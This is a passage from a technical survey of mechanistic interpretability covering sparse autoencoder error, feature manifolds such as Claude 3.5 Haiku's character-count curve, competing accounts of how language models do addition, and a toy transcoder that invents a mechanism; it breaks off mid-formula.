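Dense structure may also account for some of SAEs' reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that this error falls as SAEs grow, but a curve that levels off above zero fits the data much better than one that keeps falling towards zero. They suggested that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, including some that may be close to random noise.

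The overall error can also be misleadingly small when one direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance in the activations but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction. For the public Gemma Scope SAEs, the error was nearly the same with and without the main direction.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector x − x̂ in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation, training it on 150,000 activations and testing it on 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A linear prediction of the error's squared length usually did better, explaining 70–95%.

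These predictions would have failed if SAEs had captured every linear direction and left only noise, so Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Shrinkage cannot be the main reason, because a prediction that only corrected for shrinkage would point along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the actual similarity was about 0.5. Engels and colleagues suggested adding low-rank dense channels to SAEs, and Deng and colleagues later did so.

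By contrast, in the middle layers the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, but it fell when more latents were active. This suggests that the limit on active latents causes some of the error and that a bigger dictionary will not remove it. Choosing the active latents with a better search algorithm reduced the total error by 3–5% but left this part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder is not its main cause.

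Both parts affected the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the SAE's reconstruction, the model recovered performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. The unpredictable part seems to contain fewer ordinary features. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and the first SAE's latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

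*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a different result for another kind of SAE. The part of the activations that this SAE discarded was mostly orthogonal to the direction that matters for the next prediction. The model predicted better from the reconstruction than from its own activations, and adding the discarded part back raised the loss by 0.33. A sparsity prior can therefore remove parts of the activations that do not help the immediate prediction. But a reconstruction that improves the model's predictions is not a faithful copy of what the model computes, and the entropy latents show that a direction can matter without favouring any particular token.

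Some of the missing linear structure may be sparse. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical text and explained up to 20% more variance. They attribute much of the linear error in ordinary SAEs to having too few latents to cover every subject, so that the dictionaries learn only common, generic patterns. Rare medical features missing from a general dictionary would also produce a linearly predictable error, even though they are sparse.

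## Counting characters in a line: one curve divided into many features

Some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 track how far a token is from the last full stop or line break. A model needs a more exact measure of position to predict where lines end in text with a fixed line width, such as source code, emails and scanned court rulings. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found ten sparse latents that each detect a range of character counts, then described them more simply as one curve.

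The model receives text as tokens, without a count of the characters in each one. In one test prompt, lines have a limit of 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the next word were "tin" instead, it would fit. To predict both cases correctly, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

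For systematic tests, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Ten latents along one curve

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with ten million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. The researchers averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten whose activation rose and fell smoothly with the count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for instance, and another between about 45 and 65. Latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. At most counts, two of the ten were active.

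This overlap suggested that the latents were approximating something continuous. The researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, then found the directions in which these averages varied most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. Within this six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. A smooth curve or surface like this, along which a quantity varies, is called a manifold. A reconstruction from the ten latents alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

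A linear probe also predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985), but this does not mean that the model stores the count along a straight line. A linear probe can also predict the count from a curve if the curve's projection onto some direction increases steadily with the count.

The researchers ran two experiments to test whether Haiku uses the subspace. In the first, they ablated it in one early layer and compared the effect with that of ablating random subspaces of the same size. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. Ablating a subspace can also remove unrelated features that share its directions, but the researchers argue that this is less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for superposition.

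The second experiment was more precise. On the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. This test moves the activations towards values that occur in normal text, so its effect is less likely to come from damage to the model than the effect of removing Gemma's dense scaffold.

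### Rotating one curve against another

An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Haiku stores the width of a line on a second curve, at the newline that ends the line. The count and width curves are only loosely aligned in the residual stream, where Gurnee and colleagues report that their probe directions have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Some heads, which they call boundary heads, rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends to the newline when the current count is just below the line width, whatever that width is. A random head from the same layer showed almost no alignment.

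If counts and widths lay along straight lines, their dot product would be proportional to the count times the width, so a high value would not mean that the line was nearly full. The product would be 2,100 for 42 characters in a 50-character line and 13,500 for 90 characters in a 150-character line, although the second line has far more room left. On a curve, the dot product can peak where the count and the width are a fixed distance apart.

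A single boundary head can't distinguish all the distances that matter. The first one the researchers examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku has several, usually in sets of about three, and each rotates the curves by a different amount, so their summed output does distinguish these distances. A circuit search with a tight size limit might keep one of these heads and drop the others, and the resulting circuit would fail to distinguish a nearly full line from one with room for two more words.

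Late in the model, Haiku represents the space remaining and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the error comes from Haiku's predictions of the next word.

### Many heads build the curve

Several heads compute the count together. Each important head in the first layer (layer 0) attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens and spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. Since a token averages about four characters, this head's output favours a count of around 16 before it switches and up to about 48 afterwards. The head then adjusts its output for words that are longer or shorter than average.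 Other heads switch at other distances.

Each of these heads writes almost along a single direction, and the curve appears only in their sum. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The computation is therefore spread over several parts, but far fewer than the hundred equal contributors in the earlier example. The researchers ignored the MLP layers because attention heads affected the count four times as much. If the two effects add up, about a fifth of the total would fall outside their explanation.

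They used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some counting heads attend to "@@" in code diffs, where it marks a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that disrupted the prediction most also tended to draw the most attention away from the newline.

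### Why sparsity divides a curve

Representing the count with one fixed set of directions would take at least six latents, all of them active on almost every token. If ten latents each cover a range of counts instead, only two or three need to be active at a time. This takes up more of the dictionary but is sparser.

A circle shows the effect in two dimensions. Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE's latents point in evenly spaced directions. The SAE can rebuild every point exactly from the two nearest latents. If only one latent may be active, the nearest one gives an approximation.

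| Latents | Share of the circle on which each is active, two at a time | Average total activation, two at a time | Average squared error with only one active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 8% | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Rebuilding a point takes less total activation on average when neighbouring latents lie closer together. An L1 penalty therefore favours dividing the curve more finely, even though the reconstruction is perfect and two latents are active however finely it is divided. If only one latent can be active, finer division is favoured because it lowers the reconstruction error. Researchers call this tiling because each latent covers a patch of the manifold.

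Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle. Adding latents lowered the loss slightly, and the SAEs could use dozens before the loss levelled off.

### Latents taken from rarer features

Even a slight gain can matter when the curve is active on a large share of tokens. Suppose a circle is active on half of all tokens and λ is 0.1. Ignoring shrinkage, going from 8 to 24 latents lowers the expected loss by about 0.0025, or 0.00015 for each added latent. A new latent for a feature of strength 1 that appears on one token in 10,000 lowers it by only 0.00009, so the loss is lower if training divides the circle further and leaves the rare feature out.

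Michaud and colleagues analysed this competition for a whole dictionary. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, common manifolds take a growing share of the latents as the SAE gets larger. In a simulation with α = 0.5 where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

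Their own experiments also provide the best argument against this worry. When the signal varied in strength as well as in position on the circle, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The encoder may explain this, because a latent in these SAEs activates when the input's component along its direction passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent would stay inactive for a point of strength 0.5 lying exactly in its direction but activate for a point of strength 2 that is 60 degrees away, so it could not cover one narrow patch at every strength. A TopK encoder compares latents with one another, so it might still tile, but they tested only threshold encoders on these shapes.

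They leave open what happens in real models. Heavy tiling should produce many latents that point in almost the same direction, but few latents in the public Gemma 2 SAEs do. In one of those SAEs, the most similar pairs each included a latent that was never active.

Gurnee and colleagues' results for Haiku's counting latents are also reassuring. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, so a larger dictionary did not keep cutting it into finer pieces. It did split some latents into several that covered roughly the same range. Of three that covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, one responded to all line widths, one mainly to wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

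### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold.

| | Number of latents | Which are active together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | No more than the dimensions the manifold spans | The same small group at every point |
| Shattering | Many more | Almost none, since each covers its own patch |
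| Dilution | Many more | Overlapping groups that change along the manifold |

All three can reconstruct the data well. Haiku's ten latents are closest to shattering, though neighbouring latents overlap. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst for interpretation, because several latents cover each patch and no simple rule relates them.

To see how sparsity affects the outcome, they built synthetic data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four present in each sample. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and budgets from 3 to 25. For each shape, they selected as many latents as it has dimensions and measured how much of the shape those latents could reconstruct. This score was highest at a budget of about 4 and fell on either side. Larger budgets led to dilution, where more latents became active at each point and individual latents became less specific.

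Four active latents match four shapes in number but do not fully capture them. The shapes span 2.6 dimensions each on average, so capturing four of them would take about ten active latents. The peak at 4 is only the best score among these SAEs, and the latents separated most cleanly into groups by shape at larger budgets, about 8 to 16. As with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's blended features, the right budget depends on the structure of the data, but here it also depends on what a researcher wants from the latents.

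Bhalla and colleagues then examined five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ages, temperatures, colours, days and years all formed smooth shapes in the activations, and moving an activation along a shape changed the model's output gradually, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The SAEs did not capture these shapes compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added latents, and levelled off only well past the shapes' number of dimensions. The researchers classify this as dilution. The result is an average over shapes and SAE types, so some combinations may have done better than others.

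Not all of the division looks arbitrary. In the case of years, many latents were active for one year in every ten, following the last digit, while others followed the decade, and a person might well divide years the same way.

### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many latents, a researcher can try to find which ones belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, because latents at distant points on a curve can point in unrelated directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of activity. They set s_i to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

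p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i).

The term h_i accounts for how often a latent is active. The coupling J_ij is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, so it can join detectors for 20 and 90 characters, whose coupling is negative because they are never active together. A final check keeps only groups whose activity has few dimensions.

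On the Llama SAEs, the researchers compared five measures of relatedness using the three best latents for each of three known shapes. The Ising couplings separated the shapes clearly, but so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Similarity of direction failed to separate them. This was an easy test because the nine latents were chosen with the help of labels. Run without labels on a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and produced a candidate for a new group, degrees of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround because many latents respond to several things at once, which blurs the groups.

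Two other findings support reading latents in groups. When the same researchers compared different SAEs, they found little agreement between individual latents but close agreement on the layout of each manifold. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, similarly found that latents that change between training runs lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur. However, these unstable latents individually contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Instability therefore doesn't always mean that an SAE has split up an important manifold.

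### The curve in open models

Only Anthropic can inspect Claude's activations, so other researchers have looked for the curve in public models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks, Pythia-410m 63.8%, and GPT-2 XL 19.7%. GPT-2 XL is larger than Pythia-410m, so training data probably matters more than size.

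Models that did the task well had smooth, ordered curves. Three dimensions captured 94–98% of the variance in their average activations, and SAE latents for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B peaked at character counts across the whole line, much as in Haiku. Automatic labels for these latents often omitted their role in tracking position. The evidence is correlational. Also, because the lines were wrapped at a single width, the number of characters so far determined the number remaining, so the probes could not distinguish the two. This may be one reason the signal peaked in later layers than it did in Haiku.

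Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in four other ordered quantities, using two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. The representations of table columns and bracket nesting depth each varied mainly along one dimension. Code indentation needed two or three dimensions, and number size needed four or five, with no clear order. For brackets, 15 of the 20 SAE latents that varied most in Gemma-2-2B each responded most strongly to particular depths. But the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, with depth 0 far from the rest. One distant point is enough to make a single dimension account for most of the variance, so the bracket result is weak evidence for an ordered curve. No latent in either Gemma model rose or fell steadily with number size.

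### Curves that a model does not use

A visible curve may also play no part in a particular computation. Models place numbers on a helix and can use it for addition, but *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers without it. Although the numbers lay on a curve, swapping a single component of the activation between prompts was enough to change which number the model chose. An attention head copies the size of the first number to the second number's position, where the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions and form a plane. Swapping the part of the activation in that plane changed the answer about as reliably as swapping the whole residual stream there. In Haiku, by contrast, the boundary heads align counts with widths at a fixed offset, which a single direction could not support.

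The comparison in Qwen also shows that a model can itself divide a computation into local pieces. Some neurons in layer 14 respond only within part of the plane, comparing numbers in a limited range, and neurons in layer 15 combine their outputs into an overall answer. These are the network's own neurons, so the division did not come from an explanation method's sparsity prior.

### The complexity tax

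Gurnee and colleagues say that sparse latents impose a "complexity tax" on an explanation because they break a simple object into many parts and interactions. If ten latents represent the count and ten represent the line width, describing one boundary head's behaviour takes a table of 100 interactions, whereas describing it as a rotation by a fixed offset takes one sentence. They regard both descriptions as true and want methods that would find the simpler one automatically.

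They also credit the latents with the discovery. They first tried patching and probing alone, partly to test whether latents were useful, but made little progress. They did not know to separate the character count from the line width, did not expect the model to store the width only at newlines, and trained probes that looked for a single straight direction. A graph of how latents influenced one another on one prompt then showed width, position and distance from the limit as separate quantities. But dozens of latents seemed only vaguely related to newlines until the researchers measured them on text with known line widths.

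This is one team's account of one project, not a controlled comparison, and it comes from a laboratory that develops these sparse methods. Sinii and Balagansky later used probes and averages to find the curve in open models before they examined any latents, but they knew from the Haiku study what to measure. The geometric method depends on such knowledge because researchers must label every token with its count before they can average the activations at each count.

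## Addition: a few heuristic neurons or a pattern across many

Many language models can complete "27 + 35 =" without writing out any working. Two teams explained how by selecting 1–2% of a model's neurons. One team describes these neurons as a collection of separate rules, while the other describes them as parts of a rotation, similar to the one Claude 3.5 Haiku applies to its character counts. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models does not explain the difference.

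### Neurons as separate rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) worked mainly on Llama 3 8B, using problems in all four basic operations that the model answers correctly. They first replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on an unrelated problem, and measured how far this moved the model from the right answer towards the other problem's answer. A few heads and most MLP layers mattered. When the outputs of all other heads and MLP layers were replaced with averages, the remaining circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. This score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even if a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit.

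They then made the same replacement for single neurons in the last 16 layers, where the model forms the answer. For each operation, they kept the 200 neurons per layer with the largest effects, about 1.5% of the layer. These neurons were enough for high faithfulness.

To interpret a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of operands and checked which number tokens its output promotes. One neuron is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those numbers. Other neurons respond to remainders, digit patterns or equal operands. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most strongly had enough overlap with the prompts the rule covers. By this test, 91% of the selected neurons followed at least one rule. They acknowledge that they defined the rules by looking for patterns people can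 recognise.

Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other rules that promote the same answer. They call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

A list of the rules that apply to a problem doesn't explain why the model gets it wrong, because the list leaves out how strongly each neuron supports the correct number. Problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct number slightly less total support.

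### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* by studying how models represent numbers. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They also included a wave with a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people count in base 10.

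They then modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of nine functions: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each period places the numbers on a circle, and the term a stretches the circles into what the researchers call a generalized helix. To test the fit, they inserted the fitted helix into a run on a different problem. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than those nine directions, so number representations probably contain other structure too.

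In GPT-J, they describe addition in four steps:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at its own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14–18 produce the helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19–27 turn that helix into a higher score for the answer.

This account also depends on selecting a subset of the model's components. Twenty of the 448 heads reproduced 83.9% of the heads' full effect, and 11 of the 28 MLP layers reproduced 95% of the MLP layers' full effect. The researchers used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect and kept 4,587 neurons, or 1%. With the other neurons replaced by averages, the model could still complete 80% of prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to the kept neurons with fitted waves, about 75% of that performance remained.

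The main gap is in the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### 27 + 35 in both accounts

On the helix, adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle.

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Sum | Numbers at that angle |
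|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, … |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, … |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | 62, 162, … |

The period of 100 gives the approximate size of the answer, and the short periods make it precise. On the circle with period 100, 61 and 62 are only 3.6° apart, but on the circle with period 2, which separates even and odd numbers, they are opposite each other.

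In the heuristic account, some neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as 27 being odd, and pass information to later layers. Others respond to the result and promote matching numbers. Suppose one neuron promotes the numbers from 55 to 69, another promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and a third promotes even numbers. (The types of rule come from Nikankin and colleagues, but these rules are made up.) If each neuron adds 1 to the score of every number it promotes, 62 scores 3 and no other number scores more than 2.

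The same neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron is active when cos(2π(s − 62)/T) is above 0.9, where s is the sum. With T = 10, it is active only when the sum ends in 2, which looks like a remainder rule. With T = 100, it is active for sums from 55 to 69, which looks like a range rule, but it is also active from 155 to 169, whereas a true range rule would cover only one band.

The accounts differ on how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that the model builds a helix for the sum and that later layers use it. As evidence, they replaced the activation at GPT-J's last token with a helix fitted to the sum. In some layers, this worked better than keeping only the 27 directions in which the activations vary most. The independent-rules account gives no reason to expect this result.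 However, the helix works less well outside addition and subtraction, which fits the view of Nikankin and colleagues, who cover all four operations, that waves are only part of the mechanism.

### Neurons grouped by period

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the two accounts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents months on a circle of 12, but it finds the answer without using that circle, by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered 14 and sometimes 114, which is at the same position as 14 on a circle with a period of 100.

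To find the neurons responsible, the researchers located the subspace that carries the answer in layer 18 and kept the neurons whose outputs lie largely within it. Only 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer, passed the threshold. Ablating them lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating every other MLP neuron in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Within a group, the outputs add up to an arrow that points to the answer's position on that circle. For 18 + 4, the period-10 group's arrow points to 2, the last digit of 22. The arrow's direction depends on the whole group, although a single neuron may look like a rule for odd or even results.

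The threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from problems with two large operands. The short list therefore describes last digits better than it describes the size of large sums.

A different selection rule gives a very different count. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes one pair of digits from another, separately for units, tens and hundreds. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of each layer's MLP neurons qualified for one of these groups. When they ran 347 + 231 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512, the model answered 573, which combines the first sum's hundreds and tens with the second sum's last digit. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of addition problems for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

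| Study | Criterion for keeping a neuron | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Replacing its activation changes the answer | 1.5% of each late layer |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Gradients predict that replacing it changes the answer | 1% of the model |
| Feucht and colleagues | Its output lies largely in the answer's subspace | 0.2% of one layer |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Its activity distinguishes pairs of digits | 60.3% of each layer studied |

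These shares measure different things. A neuron can carry information about a digit without having much effect on the answer, so the 60.3% doesn't estimate how many neurons the model needs. The 1.5% also doesn't show that the other neurons do nothing. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are fragments of the digit groups. In a small exploratory check, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group.

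Their digit groups do not fully explain 27 + 35, because 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens. When they swapped in units that should have caused a carry, the last digit changed but the tens digit usually did not. They infer that the model handles carries elsewhere. The helix account needs no separate carry, because the period-100 circle adds the whole numbers.

### The same sum in words and code

If heuristic neurons are general components for arithmetic, they should also matter when the problem is not written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. They ranked neurons separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest when they kept 50–100 neurons per layer.

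They then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, copying these activations from problems written in words or code into the same problems written as equations corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction. Copying the activations of an equal number of random neurons corrected almost none.

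This is good evidence that the late layers use the same neurons in all three formats, but weaker evidence that they compute the answer the same way, because both runs have the same answer and the copied activations may already contain it.

The neurons carried over across formats better than their labels did. For addition, only 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 30.6%. The labels in any two formats still had an average overlap of 0.75. Some labels may have changed only because a neuron fell just short of the matching threshold, but the result is still a reason to treat a label as a description of a neuron on particular prompts.

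### Modular addition as a sum of slices

Small networks trained on modular addition are a better-controlled case. In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer places each number on several circles, adds the angles, and gives each candidate answer c a score close to a weighted sum of

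cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over a few frequencies k. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, and the cosines partly cancel elsewhere.

The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 27 + 35, the formula with equal weights gives 62 a score of 5 and 61 a score of −1.97. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These results strongly support a short explanation, provided that frequencies are the unit of explanation.

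The network's MLP layer has 512 neurons, however, and the analysis left open how they produce the cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for a similar network that adds modulo 59. Nearly every neuron has one main frequency and a phase φ, which is its position on the circle. Leaving out a factor that depends on a − b, its contribution to the score of c is

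w · max(0, cos(πk(a + b)/59 + φ)) · cos(2πkc/59 + 2φ),

where w is the neuron's weight. Summed over phases all around the circle, these contributions approximate an integral equal to ⅔ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), which is the required cosine up to a constant. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds up their areas.

The main network had four key frequencies. For frequency 12, the average gap between phases implies more than 100 neurons. The sum differed from the exact integral by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues also derived a guaranteed error bound from the weights, without running every input, but it was much looser, at 48–70%. In 100 of 151 training runs, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output.

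A list of the most important neurons would misdescribe this layer. The last factor in a neuron's contribution contains neither a nor b, so the neuron always favours the same answers, and the inputs change only how strongly it favours them. On a plot, the neuron would look like a heuristic, active for certain sums and promoting those sums as answers. The layer produces the exact answer by adding many such contributions.

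Suppose 120 neurons have equal weights and evenly spaced phases. All are equally important, so choosing a top ten is close to choosing at random. With w = 1, ten random phases give the right answer an average score of 1.06, with a standard deviation of 1.07, so the noise is about as large as the signal. Five evenly spaced neurons would do much better, reproducing the cosine to within several per cent. But the layer contains 24 separate sets like this, and each supplies only 1/24 of the score. A search for the smallest accurate circuit might return any one of them, and the result would look like a five-neuron mechanism.

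He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found nearly equal weights and evenly spread phases in a network of 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. For a neuron that squares its input, they split the contribution to candidate j, apart from a common factor, into

cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ),

where x and y are the operands and ω = 2πk/23. Only the first term points to the right answer. The other two can together be three times as large, but they depend on the phase and cancel when the group's phases are evenly spread.

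This network used all 11 possible frequencies, so even the number of frequencies is not always small. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the learning rule also matters, because one rule spreads a network's dependence over more frequencies.

Keeping only each neuron's largest frequency also leaves out a weaker wave that most neurons in Yip and colleagues' network have at twice that frequency. The main frequencies alone predict weak scores for some pairs of operands, because of the factor that depends on a − b. The weaker wave compensates for this, so the simple cosine formula without the factor explains 98% of the variance in the logits, compared with 86% for the formula that includes it.

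### Choosing the unit before counting

Modular multiplication shows how much the count depends on the unit being counted. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it used all the frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks appeared to use all the frequencies because those studies analyzed them with waves suited to addition.

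Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, a network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers analysed the network with waves over these exponents, its number representations became sparse and its neurons fell into clear groups by frequency.

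A sparsity prior applied to the original frequencies would have had to drop some that the network uses. Applied to neurons in the addition networks, it would have kept only a few parts of a sum. In both cases, researchers could find the short description only after changing the units they used to describe the network, and a penalty on the number of units does not make that change.

A low count does not show that the unit is right, though, so the unit needs support from a separate test. Feucht and colleagues tested the periods in Llama 3.1 8B by training probes for the waves on ordinary addition only, then using them to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved to the intended values, although the researchers had to make the waves ten times their normal size.

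## Absolute value: a sparse replacement that invents a mechanism

In the cases so far, a sparsity prior left out, merged or divided something that a network computes. It can also add a mechanism the network does not have. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder learned to recognise one particular input and output a stored answer, although the layer it imitated treats that input like any other.

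### Representation and computation

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders with the standard SAE loss, except that the target was the MLP layer's output instead of the transcoder's input.

Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers, which is hard to do with SAEs. An SAE latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own activation function, so its effect on a later latent changes from input to input. The direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is simply the earlier latent's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction.

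A transcoder can mislead researchers about a model's computation because it replaces that computation with its own, and two different computations can give the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs on new inputs. An SAE describes only what the activations contain, so in Olah's view it may be awkward for studying computation but won't mislead anyone about it. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, but an interpretable latent can still belong to the wrong computation.

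### One repeated input

Olah's layer outputs the absolute value of each number in its input, using two units per dimension:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Each xᵢ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs finds almost exactly these units.

Olah then set 5% of the inputs to the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a latent that contributes

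p · ReLU(w(p · x) − b),

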